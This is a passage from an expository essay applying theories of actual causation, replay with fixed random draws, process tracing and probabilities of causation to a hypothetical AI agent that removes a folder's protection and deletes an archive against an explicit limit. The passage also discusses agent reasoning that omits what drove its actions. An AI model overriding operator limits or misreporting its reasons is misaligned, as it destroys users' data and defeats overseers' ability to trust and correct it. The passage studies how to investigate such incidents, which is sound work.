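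An investigator can also miss a cause by leaving out a variable. Without J, the equations of the midnight-job case reduce to "Loss = D or not D", which is always 1, so nothing in the model causes the loss. Bertossi adds that only variables open to intervention can be causes, and that the choice of these variables depends on the application. An investigator who treats the agent's permission as background rules it out as a cause, much as placing it in Mackie's causal field would.

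AC2 also counts too many things as causes, because it requires only one alternative setting that changes the outcome. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, describe a robot that pushes a block while an obstacle lies well behind the block. The obstacle's position counts as a cause of the successful push, since the obstacle could have been in front. By the same reasoning, the Queen of England's failure to water someone's flowers caused them to wither. The head of the company could have unplugged the server that evening, so adding a variable for that would make her a cause of the loss too.

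The usual remedy is to rank situations by how normal they are and ignore alternatives that are too abnormal. Chuck and colleagues object that nobody can write such a ranking by hand for a large environment. They propose learning from data which variables affect the outcome in each situation. At position 20, the obstacle is in a region where moving it slightly would not affect the block, so their method does not count it as a cause.

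A ranking can also exclude properties that should count as causes. In the midnight-job case, P counts as a cause only because we consider a possible night on which a scheduled job fails to run. If that night is too abnormal to consider, P is no longer a cause. A defender could answer that the actual night was abnormal too, because the agent broke an explicit instruction, but then whether P is a cause depends on whether a job failing to run is more abnormal than an agent disobeying an instruction.

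### Beckers's alternative

Beckers complains that the debate has focused on how to ignore a backup and has hardly asked why anyone should. His answer starts from the fact that a causal model is usually just the simplest one that fits the available data, so the true model may allow outcomes that nobody has observed yet. For example, an investigator might know the midnight job only from its settings and never have seen it delete anything.

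His models can be nondeterministic, which means that an equation may leave more than one value open. To simplify a model, he removes an arrow from one variable to another and leaves open whatever the missing variable used to settle. In the midnight-job case, removing the arrow from J to Loss gives:

> Loss = 1 if D = 1; otherwise Loss may be 0 or 1

In this simplified model, the archive might have survived without P. On Beckers's definition, one event is an actual cause of another if the second depends on the first in this weak sense in at least one permitted simplification. P is therefore an actual cause of the loss. An arrow may be removed only if no other route still links its two variables, so the arrow from D to Loss must stay while D still affects Loss through J.

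When P and L are each enough for the outcome and the model leaves out O, Beckers's definition counts each of them as a cause by itself, as Mackie's account does and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition does not. When the model includes O, both definitions count only L as a cause. Beckers's earlier definition was sensitive to added variables in a worse way. If Billy shatters a bottle with a rock while Suzy does nothing, her failure to throw should not count as a cause, but the earlier definition made it one when the model included a variable for whether Suzy's aim was accurate. The new definition avoids this.

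Beckers admits that his approach needs a very broad notion of what is possible. A model with no arrows is a simplification of any model, though he ranks it as the least plausible. Most companies would also want a stronger statement from an investigation than "The archive might have survived."

According to *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024), most work on actual causation has dealt with deterministic systems. The paper says Beckers's models have greater expressive power but offer no clear way to represent some aspects of actions unfolding over time. An agent's session consists of such actions.

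### Finding actual causes by computer

With four variables, an investigator can check the definition by hand. Each variable can belong to the candidate cause, keep its actual value or follow its equation, so n yes-or-no variables give up to 3ⁿ combinations, which is 81 for four variables and about 23 trillion for 28. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large model.

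Their basic algorithm tries small sets of changes first and keeps only the most promising ones at each step. A second algorithm uses the causal graph to look for causes among the variables that directly affect the outcome, then works backwards through the variables that affect those. They tested both on models in which several attackers try to steal a computer's master key. With ten attackers (roughly 110 variables), an exact version of the backward search found every cause in 1.23 seconds on average, using about 60,000 evaluations of the model. These models have a regular structure, since each cause involves only one or two attackers.

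On 300 small random models with five to ten variables, keeping only four candidates at each step gave exactly the right causes in 59% of cases, and keeping 256 gave them in 83%. When Reyd and colleagues added incorrect arrows to the causal graph, the backward search took longer but still found every cause, whereas it missed some when they removed real arrows. An investigator who is unsure whether one variable affects another should therefore leave the arrow in.

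None of those tests involved a neural network. In an August 2026 preprint, Strobel and colleagues explain a network's output when structural equations link its inputs. In one example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the bank's limit of 0.5. High expenses are an actual cause, because changing them lowers the score to 0.41. Negative cash flow is another, but only if the applicant's unsecured exposure stays at its actual value. Their algorithm calculates upper and lower bounds on the score for a group of combinations at once. It discards the group if no combination could change the decision, and splits it if the bounds are inconclusive.

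With a limit of 180 seconds per case, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 variables. The median time rose from 3.6 seconds with six variables to 34.5 seconds with 28. A third of the runs timed out with 30 variables, and all of them did with 34. Checking every combination was possible only up to 20 variables, and wherever both methods finished, they found the same causes. The heuristic search from Reyd and colleagues was faster on models with up to ten variables but timed out on most runs with 14. Network size had little effect on running time.

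Strobel and colleagues also applied the algorithm to a network that flags American food-assistance cases for error checks. The algorithm took a median of 4.6 seconds per household. When they ignored the links between the inputs, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found this way were spurious.

Urbaniak and colleagues give up exact answers so they can handle larger models. They score a candidate cause by the average difference it makes over randomly chosen sets W, whereas AC2 requires only that one suitable set exist. In their tests, exact search hit its 60-minute limit at about 17 variables, while sampling continued to between 73 and 145. Sampling attributed the outcome correctly more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables. Alice's gender scores higher than her credit (0.263 to 0.199), but the order reverses if nothing is held fixed. Sampling can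 miss a cause that only a few sets W would reveal.

An investigator could not apply any of these algorithms to P directly. Strobel and colleagues look for causes among a network's inputs and leave the network unchanged, whereas P is a property of the network. The investigator would have to add P as a variable, with an equation for what the agent does without it. Because that equation is in dispute, the investigator would have to get it by running the model.

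### Replaying the run with the same luck

Suppose an investigator has a version of the model with P suppressed. Running it on the recorded input with fresh random numbers shows what such a model might do. If it leaves the archive intact, the reason could be either the suppression of P or the new random numbers. The replay therefore has to reuse the random numbers from the original run, just as the equations above keep the background fixed.

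The Gumbel-max method makes this possible by separating luck from probability. For each possible next token i, the software draws a number uᵢ at random between 0 and 1 and converts it to gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ). It then chooses the token with the highest score:

> score of i = ln(pᵢ) + gᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i, and this procedure selects token i with exactly that probability. The g's are the only source of randomness and do not depend on the model, so an investigator can reuse them with different weights. Once they are fixed, the model and its input determine the output, so there is a definite answer to what this run would have been without P.

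The table treats the fatal step as a choice between three continuations, with invented numbers.

| Continuation | Probability with P | Probability without P | g | Score with P | Score without P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete the archive | 0.30 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.80 | −4.91 |
| delete temporary files | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.3 | −0.39 | 0.14 |
| ask the operator | 0.20 | 0.149 | −0.4 | −2.01 | −2.30 |

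With P, the agent deletes the archive. Without P but with the same random draws, it deletes temporary files, so the deletion at this step depended on P. If the first g had been 7.5, deleting the archive would have scored highest both with P (6.30) and without it (0.59). P would then have made no difference to the choice, and the deletion would count as unlucky sampling even though P had raised its probability 300-fold.

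Under the regularity account, there were two possible answers about such an unlucky draw, depending on how the investigator classified the random number. The replay gives a single answer, but that answer still doesn't satisfy a believer in powers, who can say that P was operating in the unlucky run too.

If the software saved the random numbers, or the seed that generated them, the investigator can reuse them. If it saved only the text, the investigator has to draw new numbers and keep those that make the model with P reproduce the text. The result is then a probability for this run. With the probabilities in the table, about one in 300 of the draws that lead to a deletion with P also do so without it. When nothing is known about the chance factors, the conclusion is weaker. In an example from Beckers, a patient fails to recover after the usual treatment, and both that treatment and an alternative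 work only sometimes. We can say only that the patient might have recovered with the alternative.

The answer also depends on how the software sampled. Some samplers draw a single number between 0 and 1, go down a list of tokens giving each a stretch as long as its probability, and pick the token whose stretch contains the number. Suppose the list runs "delete temporary files", "delete the archive", "ask the operator". With P, the agent deletes the archive if the number is between 0.50 and 0.80. Without P, it does so if the number is between 0.85 and 0.851. No number falls in both stretches, so with this sampler every deletion with P would have been avoided without it. The probabilities are the same as in the table, so no number of ordinary test runs could show which sampler was in use.

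If the sampler is unknown, one reason to use the Gumbel-max method is that the same random draws still select the chosen token after any change to the model that makes it more likely relative to every alternative. Sampling by going down a list of tokens can select a different token after such a change, even with the same random draw.

### What goes wrong in a real replay

Even with the same weights, input and random numbers, a replay may not reproduce the original run. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The chips that run large models may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests they are processing. The resulting tiny changes can reverse the order of two tokens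 with nearly equal scores. The agent then writes a different token, which becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

The investigator should therefore replay the unaltered model first, several times if possible. If it often leaves the archive intact, a replay without P that has the same result is very weak evidence that P caused the harm.

Keeping the random numbers also helps less once the two runs have diverged. Suppose the agent without P writes one extra word early in the session. Every later word then shifts by one place, so the random numbers that were used for the deletion command are now used for other words. From there on, the replay resembles a new session with new random numbers. A replay is most informative when the runs stay identical until just before the deletion. If they diverge in the first minute of a three-hour task, one replay gives little evidence about the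 original run, and the investigator has to rely on deletion rates over many replays.

An agent also acts on its surroundings. The recorded results of its commands are valid only while it issues the same commands, so after a divergence the investigator needs a working copy of the server as it was at the start. Other users, network delays and the clock may all have mattered, and leaving something out of the copy can change the verdict. If the copy has no scheduler, the midnight job never runs and the archive survives when P is removed, but with a scheduler the archive is lost anyway. Omitting the scheduler in effect holds J at 0, perhaps without the investigator noticing.

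Finally, the investigator has to decide when to suppress P. Suppose again that P worked through a written plan for emptying the archive. Suppressing P just before the command leaves the plan in the context, and the agent may follow it. Suppressing P from the start removes the plan too, but makes the replay much more likely to diverge early from the original session. Replaying from both points helps to show how P worked. If the archive is regularly lost when P is suppressed late and regularly survives when P is suppressed from the start, P probably worked through something the agent wrote or did earlier in the session.

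## Tracing the steps from property to harm

If a replay diverges from the original session in the first minute, an investigator can return to the recorded session and look for the steps by which P led to the deletion. On the mechanist account, these steps make the claim about P true. Investigators who prefer another account can still use them as evidence. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a step, and some have looked for the answer in physics.

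### Physical processes

When a car drives past a wall, its shadow at one moment does not cause its shadow at the next, even though the shadow, like the car, looks like a continuous process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*, philosophers in this tradition have seen their main task as distinguishing causal processes, such as a billiard ball crossing a table, from pseudo-processes, such as moving shadows and spots of light. Wesley Salmon at first distinguished them by whether they keep a mark. A scratch on the car stays there as the car drives on, but if a bump in the wall distorts the shadow, the distortion disappears once the shadow has passed the bump.

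Salmon later gave up this criterion and accepted a theory close to Phil Dowe's. Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* states his theory in two propositions. A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge. A causal interaction occurs where two such paths cross and the objects exchange a conserved quantity. When someone throws a rock through a window, the rock carries momentum from the hand to the glass and transfers some of it to the glass, so the throw causes the window to break.

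P meets this standard. The computer stores the weights as electric charges, and an unbroken series of electrical processes leads from them to the erased disk. But another such series leads from the operator's "good morning" at the start of the session to the erased disk, even if the agent would have issued the same command without the greeting. Christopher Hitchcock raised this problem with a pool example that Glennan retells. A player chalks the cue, some of the chalk passes to the cue ball and then to the eight ball, and the eight ball drops into the pocket. Each transfer is a physical interaction, but the chalk mark did not help sink the ball.

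Glennan also objects that most causal claims in biology, psychology and economics do not mention conserved quantities, although there is good evidence for many of these claims. An investigator with a complete record of the charges in the computer would still have to work out which of them amounted to P.

### Mechanisms as systems

Glennan's mechanisms are stable systems whose parts must interact according to generalisations about how a change in one part changes another. In the pool example, the description of the mechanism includes the cue's momentum but not the chalk mark, because only changing the momentum would change where the balls go.

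Mechanisms in this sense have levels. The heart is part of the circulatory system and has its own parts, such as valves and chambers. A physiologist can relate heart rate to blood pressure without describing molecules. Likewise, an investigator can trace the steps from the agent's context to its plan and then to its command, and leave the mechanisms inside the network for a separate study.

Craver objected that a description made up entirely of irrelevant features could satisfy Glennan's definition. His example describes how a connection between two nerve cells becomes stronger by giving the weight and speed of a molecule that crosses the gap between them, although the molecule's shape and charge are what matter. Glennan replies that the connection would have become stronger whatever the molecule's speed, so the speed doesn't belong in the description. The reply works, but it relies on a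 claim about what would have happened if the speed had been different. Glennan accepts this, and holds that theories based on mechanisms and theories based on interventions describe different aspects of causation. An investigator who traces the steps therefore still has to ask whether each one mattered.

Some singular causes do not work through a stable system. The squirrel, the golf ball and the acorn, for example, had never formed one before the kick. Glennan calls such one-off arrangements "ephemeral mechanisms". The archive could have been lost through one, if P led to the loss only because a tool happened to time out at the wrong moment.

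Knowing that a mechanism exists also doesn't show that it ran. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that a doctor who names a heart attack as the cause of Alf's death needs evidence of a mechanism linking the two and evidence that the heart attack made a difference. Glennan agrees that both kinds of evidence are needed. Heart attacks can kill, so this one is a candidate cause, but if Alf also had sepsis that was shutting down several organs, he might have died without the heart attack.

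### Missing safeguards

Some causes seem to involve no steps. Suppose training never gave the model a habit of checking its commands against the operator's limits, and "P" just names this gap. An absent safeguard has no path through space and time and transmits nothing, so on Dowe's theory its absence cannot have caused the deletion. The same applies to L, the missing instruction.

Dowe accepts this result and calls the relation "quasi-causation". An absence quasi-causes an outcome if something else caused the outcome and the missing event would have prevented it by interacting with that cause. Here, the agent's drive to free disk space caused the deletion, and a check would have stopped it. An investigator therefore has to establish what process actually caused the outcome and whether the missing event would have prevented it.

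Dowe admits that the distinction is hard to make in practice. Holding someone's head under water seems clearly to cause their death, but it works by keeping oxygen from them. Smoking, too, might lead to heart disease by preventing some normal process that keeps diseased cells in check. He thinks people can usually ignore the distinction, because quasi-causes also explain outcomes and give people a way to bring them about. This helps in the archive case, where it may not be clear from the log whether P pushed the agent towards deletion or weakened a restraint.

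Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, also denies that absences are causes but allows that they can explain events. To explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and that information can include what was missing. In one of her examples, Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids, but she stops and they die. Beebee says they died because Flora did not water them, even though her not watering them was not a cause.

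Anyone else could have watered the orchids, but people call an absence a cause only if it is unusual or breaks a norm, and Beebee doubts that facts about causation depend on such norms. She considers counting an absence as a cause only if the missing event could easily have happened. But if a man who never looks after his pets ignores his dog's eye infection until the dog goes blind, his taking the dog to the vet may be as remote a possibility as a stranger's taking it, and people would still blame him. Under that rule, a developer that never trained safeguards into its models would be less of a cause than a careful one that forgot to do so once.

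David Lewis thought it absurd to deny that absences can be causes, since a void would kill anyone in it. Hugh Mellor avoids the difficulty by holding that causation connects facts, and a fact can be about something that did not happen. All of these philosophers could accept the sentence "The archive was lost because the model did not check its command against the limit," but Beebee's point about norms still applies to it. Nobody at the company had locked the folder or reviewed the agent's commands either, so a report that mentions only the gap in training should explain why it singles out that gap.

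### Evidence about one individual

Cartwright has proposed a method for establishing singular claims that requires neither a matching case nor a full account of the mechanism. She contrasts the "anonymous" evidence from trials, which shows that a treatment worked for someone, with "individualized" evidence about an identified person or case. Cartwright (2015), in *Single Case Causes*, illustrates individualized evidence with a story in which she swallows a dangerous poison by mistake, realises this and takes an emetic, a drug that makes people vomit. She vomits violently and suffers no serious symptoms. Individualized evidence here would be evidence that the emetic saved her.

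Some of the evidence is indirect, because it rules out other explanations. Few people survive this poison. She did not take an antidote, her body mass is ordinary, and she had not built up a tolerance from smaller doses. Alexander Bird calls this "Holmesian inference", after Sherlock Holmes's remark that once you eliminate every other possibility, whatever remains must be responsible.

Direct evidence concerns the causal relationship itself, and Cartwright lists four kinds:

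- **The character of the effect.** Her recovery came when it should have, and she was about as well as someone would be with the amount of poison left in her body.
- **Symptoms that the cause acted.** There was a lot of poison in the vomit. An empty emetic bottle would show only that she had taken the drug.
- **Support factors.** She took the emetic before her stomach had absorbed too much of the poison.
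- **Intermediate steps.** She vomited.

### The equations behind the list

Cartwright arrived at her list by looking at how people reason in courtrooms, engineering and everyday life, and she justifies it with equations that describe what can happen to one individual. In her 2022 chapter, the basic form is:

> O = αT + W

The letters have new meanings here. O is the level of the outcome, and T is the level of the treatment or other suspected cause, which is 0 if it is absent. α is how much each unit of T contributes to O for this individual, and it depends on the support factors. W is what all the other causes contribute without interacting with T. The equation also means that the factors on the right cause the one on the left.

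As an example with invented numbers, let O be the amount of poison that leaves the patient's body, and let T be 1 if she takes the emetic. If the emetic can expel 70 milligrams (α = 70) and her body gets rid of another 5 by itself, then O is 70 × 1 + 5, or 75 milligrams. If she had waited until her stomach had absorbed all the poison, α would have been 0, and only 5 milligrams would have left her body with or without the emetic.

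In these terms, an ideal trial measures only the average of everyone's α. An average of 35 milligrams could mean that the emetic expels 35 from everyone, or 70 from half the patients and nothing from the rest. A doctor has to check a particular patient's support factors to find out which group that patient belongs to.

Each equation covers one step. To build what Cartwright calls a situation-specific causal equations model, an investigator starts with the outcome and asks what must have happened just before it, what support that step needed, and what else could have led to the same result. The investigator then repeats this for each earlier step until reaching the suspected cause. For yes-or-no facts, "and" and "or" replace the arithmetic. A simplified version of the emetic model looks like this:

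> violent vomiting = emetic or another cause of vomiting
>
> recovery = (violent vomiting and little poison absorbed) or another cause of recovery
>
> poison in the vomit = emetic and little poison absorbed

Each kind of evidence fills in part of the model. Timing the recovery, for example, checks whether the outcome is what the second equation predicts, and ruling out an antidote removes one alternative. Cartwright regards the equations as descriptions of principles that govern the individual, while Hitchcock treats them as summaries of what would have happened in various circumstances. The list of evidence works on either reading. Cartwright is less sure that it works if causation is only a physical process of the kind Salmon and Dowe describe, or if, as Anscombe thought, one event simply comes out of another.

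The equations also show how strong each kind of evidence is. Cartwright says that eliminating every alternative is conclusive, if it can really be done. So is showing that the cause and all its support factors were present, because the equations then guarantee the effect. A symptom is conclusive only if it never occurs otherwise. Intermediate steps are weaker evidence, since bad food could have made her vomit, and something else could have intervened between the vomiting and the recovery. Cartwright therefore suggests a sixth kind of evidence, that each step produced the next.

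These verdicts assume that the equations are deterministic. When the software samples commands, an agent with P and every support factor may still leave the archive intact, and eliminating every rival explanation in the log does not rule out chance.

Establishing that P was a cause in Cartwright's sense also doesn't show that the archive would have survived without P, because she, like Mackie, counts two conditions as causes if each was enough for the outcome. She thinks the ordinary concept of causation is too loose for science and policy, and that people may sharpen it in different ways for different purposes. But she calls it "science by pun" to establish a claim in one sense and then draw conclusions that follow only in another.

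The method requires some idea of how the suspected cause could produce the effect. Cartwright concedes that it doesn't help people who have no such idea, though she thinks this is rare. General theory is not enough. In her example, people can't repair their Christmas-tree lights just by knowing Maxwell's laws of electromagnetism. Similarly, an investigator can't work out when this company's software shortens the context just by knowing how language models work in general.

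### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists use process tracing to study the sequence of events in a single case. They sort evidence by how much passing a test strengthens an explanation and how much failing the test weakens it.

A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain a candidate. One hoop test for P is whether the instruction about the archive was in the context when the agent issued the command. Failing this test eliminates P, but passing it does little to prove that P acted. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing one weakens the explanation without eliminating it. According to BetterEvaluation, the name comes from finding a murder suspect with a recently fired gun. In the archive case, the smoking gun might be a line in which the agent acknowledges the limit and then says it will delete the archive anyway because nothing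 else will free enough space.

An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) defines smoking-gun evidence as sufficient to sustain one hypothesis without excluding others, so even with such evidence, P may have acted alongside a habit of treating old files as rubbish. A "doubly decisive" test would confirm one explanation and exclude the rest, but evaluators rarely have such evidence, according to BetterEvaluation.

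According to the political scientist Mahoney, hoop tests and smoking-gun tests both become "straw in the wind" tests when there is considerable doubt about the facts behind them. Such tests count for or against an explanation but don't settle whether it is correct. The hoop test for P would weaken in this way if the software had saved the context only at the start of the session, because the investigator would have to guess what it still contained three hours later.

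### What to look for in the archive case

The table applies Cartwright's list to the session in which the agent deleted the archive.

| Kind of evidence | What to look for | What would count against P |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives eliminated | The input for the fatal step contains the instruction, and earlier commands show that the agent knew which folder was the archive | The instruction is missing, or the agent mistook the archive for another folder |
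| Character of the effect | The agent deleted the archive when permitted deletions had run out, and stopped once it had enough space | It deleted the archive first, or went on deleting after it had reached its target |
| Symptoms that P acted | The agent marked the folder as protected, then removed the protection or wrote a command to get round it | It gave up other space it needed because a limit forbade the deletion |
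| Support factors | The disk was still too full, and the limit stood in the way of finishing | The task was already complete, or an easy permitted option remained |
| Intermediate steps | The agent measured the archive, compared it with the space still needed and prepared the command | It ran a general clean-up script that never singled out the archive |
| Each step producing the next | In replays from that point, changing the plan changes the command | The same command follows whatever the plan contains |

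Some entries are stronger evidence than others. A missing instruction rules P out, whatever the other rows show. Deleting the archive first makes P less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an agent with P might also take the quickest route to its target and ignore the permitted ones. To weigh that entry, an investigator would have to know from other sessions how this agent usually breaks a limit.

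The third row is the easiest to misread. A message such as "I must finish this task at all costs" is evidence that the model has P, just as the empty bottle is evidence that someone took the emetic. If the agent notes why a folder is protected and then removes the protection, that is better evidence that P affected what it did in this session. The investigator still has to check that removing the protection led to the deletion, since the agent might have unlocked the folder only to measure it.

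### The agent's written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning is not necessarily an accurate record of the intermediate steps, because the text may have had no influence on the command or may leave out the factor that did.

An investigator can check for influence by editing the text. Suppose the agent wrote "I will empty the archive" before it issued the command. The investigator replaces this sentence with "I will compress the logs" and runs the model from that point many times. If the model still deletes the archive in most runs, the original sentence was probably not a step by which P led to the deletion.

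To check the agent's reasoning for omissions, the investigator has to introduce a factor whose influence is known. For example, they could add a message to a set of test sessions telling the agent that a manager is waiting for the disk, then rerun each session with the same random draws. Suppose the message changes the agent's command in 80 sessions, and the reasoning mentions the manager in 20 of them. The reasoning then omitted an influence on the command in 60 of the 80 sessions, or 75%. This figure would apply only to this message and this kind of task, and the agent might be more or less open about overriding a limit.

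Because of such omissions, an admission in the text is stronger evidence for P than silence is against it. Suppose the agent admits to overriding a limit in 25% of the sessions in which P causes a deletion, and writes a similar admission in 1% of the sessions in which something else causes it. An admission is then 25 times as likely if P caused the deletion, which makes it close to a smoking gun. Silence is nearly as likely either way (75% against 99%), so it hardly counts against P. Treating the admission as a hoop test, which P must pass to remain a candidate, would wrongly clear P in 75% of the sessions where it caused the deletion.

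People often ask the agent afterwards why it acted as it did. The model generates its answer from the question and whatever remains of the session in its context. This answer came after the deletion, so it cannot have been one of the steps that led to the deletion. It may still be correct, but the investigator should check it against the log before relying on it.

### Fitting a story to the log

A long session contains hundreds of commands and messages, so someone who already suspects P can pick out a dozen that make a convincing story. They can read urgent messages from the agent as determination to finish and calm ones as an attempt to hide its intentions. They can take an early measurement of the archive as planning for the deletion and a late one as desperation. Because they could interpret any log this way, the story's fit with this log is no evidence for P. Someone who suspects L could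 tell an equally convincing story from the same log.

Nosek et al. (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, describe a similar problem in science. Researchers use existing observations to generate hypotheses (postdiction) and need new observations to test them (prediction). Mistaking postdiction for prediction makes findings less credible. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as more predictable once one knows it, makes this mistake hard to avoid. Nosek et al. recommend preregistration, in which researchers decide on their questions and analysis plan before they observe the outcomes.

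The investigator knows that the archive is gone but has not yet read the rest of the log, checked the server's own records or run new tests. Before doing so, the investigator can write down where P and L lead to different expectations. If P was at work, the saved input for the fatal step should contain the instruction, and the agent should have handled the archive differently from unprotected folders. If L is true, the instruction should be missing, and the agent should have treated the archive like any other large folder. The investigator should also set numerical thresholds in advance, such as how many of 100 new sessions must end in a forbidden deletion for the result to count in favour of P.

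Another safeguard is to test the people who read the logs by giving them some logs from sessions where the instruction had dropped out of the context and some from sessions where it had not. The inputs and final commands are removed from all the logs first. If the readers find "signs of P" equally often in both groups, those signs are useless for telling P from L, however persuasive they looked in the original log.

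Some researchers question the usual case for preregistration. *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, from Rubin's newsletter, quotes Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who complained in 2026 that people have taken for granted that researchers show hindsight bias about their own predictions. But even an investigator with a perfect memory could stretch a vague prediction to fit the results, and writing the prediction down in advance makes this harder.

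An investigator can also use ideas that come from reading the log. *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science* (Fairfield and Charman, 2018) aims to put research that moves back and forth between theory and data on a firmer footing. On a Bayesian view, how strongly a piece of evidence supports P depends on how probable that evidence would be if P had acted and if it had not, regardless of when someone thought of P. But a person who has already seen the evidence may misjudge those probabilities. If the log unexpectedly shows that another program renamed the archive an hour before the deletion, the investigator should add this to the list of rival explanations. Before reading that program's records, the investigator should write down what else to expect if the renaming led to the deletion.

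## Estimating how probable it is that the property caused this outcome

Even a detailed log may not show whether P or an unlucky draw led to the deletion. Replays can help by showing how often the agent deletes the archive with and without P. Suppose an investigator replays the session 200 times from the start with fresh random numbers, and the agent deletes the archive in 60 of them. In another 200 replays with P suppressed, it does so in 12. The instruction stays in the context every time, which removes L from the comparison. The calculations below also assume that suppressing P changes nothing else in the model.

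### The excess fraction

The deletion rate is 30% with P and 6% without it. If 12 of the 60 deletions would have happened anyway, the other 48 are extra. The excess fraction is the extra deletions' share of the total:

> (0.30 − 0.06) / 0.30 = 0.80

Epidemiologists often calculate the excess fraction from the relative risk, which is the first rate divided by the second. Here the relative risk is 5, so the excess fraction is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

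Another 400 replays would give slightly different counts. The usual allowance for this starts from the natural logarithm of the relative risk, which has a standard error of:

> √(1/60 − 1/200 + 1/12 − 1/200) = 0.30

The logarithm of 5 is 1.61. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of it gives a 95% interval of 2.8 to 9.0 for the relative risk, and so about 0.64 to 0.89 for the excess fraction. With 20,000 replays of each version and the same rates, the interval for the excess fraction would shrink to between 0.79 and 0.81.

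### Whether this deletion was one of the extra ones

It is tempting to read 0.80 as the probability that the archive would have survived without P. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call that quantity the probability of necessity. They define it as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did in fact occur. Rates alone generally do not fix its value, but they do limit it. When an experimenter decides which runs have P, as in the replays, the limits are:

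> lowest value: (0.30 − 0.06) / 0.30 = 0.80
>
> highest value: 0.30 / 0.30 = 1

(The top line of the second fraction is the smaller of two numbers, the deletion rate with P and the survival rate without it, which is 0.94.)

A range remains because the two rates don't show how often P prevents a deletion. Suppose there are 200 runs, each of which could go ahead with or without P under the same luck. The agent deletes the archive in 60 of them (30%) with P and in 12 (6%) without it. If P never prevents a deletion, those 12 runs are among the 60, so 12 of the 60 deletions would have happened anyway and the probability of necessity is 0.80. If P prevents all 12, for instance by leading the agent to delete the system logs instead, then none of the 60 deletions would have happened without P, and the probability is 1.

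More replays cannot close this gap. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the same point about lawsuits over drugs, where even the best possible data on a drug's general effects on patients leave a range of values for the probability that it harmed a particular patient.

An example from a thesis by Borner shows how far the excess fraction can fall below the probability of necessity. A snake's poison kills half the people it bites. An antidote always neutralises the poison, but it also kills half the people who take it, through a different chemical process. A doctor withholds the antidote and the patient dies. The antidote's opposite effects cancel out, as with Cartwright's contraceptive pill, so the death rate is 50% with or without it and the excess fraction for withholding it is zero. Yet this patient died of the poison, which the antidote would have neutralised,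 and giving it would have left a 50% chance of survival. The probability that withholding it was a cause of this death is therefore 0.5.

Sometimes a second kind of data narrows the range. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who chose to take a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned to the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it. Those figures give an excess fraction of only 0.125. But among patients who made their own choice, 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users died.

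According to the experiment, 28 of those 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. All 28 of those deaths occurred among the non-users, so none of the users would have died without the drug. Both users who died would therefore have lived, and the probability of necessity is 1, apart from sampling error. The experiment alone could not show this, because it did not reveal that terminally ill patients avoid the drug when they have a choice.

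Records of an agent's ordinary use could help in the same way if some operators had chosen a version without P. But both sets of data would have to cover the same kind of task, and the calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the experiment had found 13 deaths per 1,000 without the drug instead of 14, it would have implied that only 26 of the 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug, even though 28 non-users actually died.

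Knowing how a cause works can also narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete causal knowledge to exclude some possibilities that the rates leave open.

### How often P would be enough by itself

The probability of necessity is the probability that the deletion depended on P. Someone who holds a causal-powers account wants to know how probable it is that P produced the deletion, even if something else would have produced it in P's absence. The psychologist Patricia Cheng's theory of causal power offers a way to estimate this second probability.

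Let q be P's generative power, the probability that it is enough to bring about a deletion in a given run. Cheng's formula assumes that P and the background causes work independently and that P never prevents a deletion. The rates then combine like the two routes to recovery in Woodward's example of the sick patient:

> 0.30 = 0.06 + q − (0.06 × q)
>
> q = 0.24 / 0.94 = 0.255

In 188 of 200 runs, the agent without P leaves the archive intact, and adding P leads to a deletion in 48 of those 188. This fraction, 0.255, is Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding the cause would bring about the outcome in a case that had neither. They note that it coincides with a measure epidemiologists use for how susceptible a population is to a risk. If P sometimes prevents deletions, the probability of sufficiency could be as high as 0.30/0.94, or 0.319.

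Cheng and Laura Novick applied the theory to single cases in 2005. On their formula, the probability that P produced a deletion that occurred in its presence is q divided by the deletion rate:

> 0.255 / 0.30 = 0.85

This is higher than 0.80 because one group of runs counts differently in the two figures. Under Cheng's assumptions, the 60 deletions divide roughly as follows.

| What was enough for the deletion | Deletions | Share of the 60 |
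|---|---|---|
| P but not the background causes | 48 | 0.80 |
| Both P and the background causes | 3 | 0.05 |
| The background causes but not P | 9 | 0.15 |

The archive would have survived without P only in the first row. Cheng and Novick credit P with the first two rows.

Borner calculates such figures by listing every combination of hidden circumstances, discarding those that conflict with what happened, and adding up the probabilities of the remaining ones in which the candidate was an actual cause. In his forest-fire example, two possible causes are present and the forest burns. The probability that each was enough on its own is 0.538, and each has a 0.231 probability of being the only one that was enough. Each therefore has a probability of 0.538 + 0.231 = 0.769 of being a cause. The figures fit two causes that each start a fire 70% of the time. The two probabilities add up to more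 than 1 because both can cause the same fire.

The figure of 0.85 depends heavily on independence. If P would also have been enough in every run where luck leads to deletion without P, the second row contains 12 deletions, the third contains none, and P was enough in all 60.

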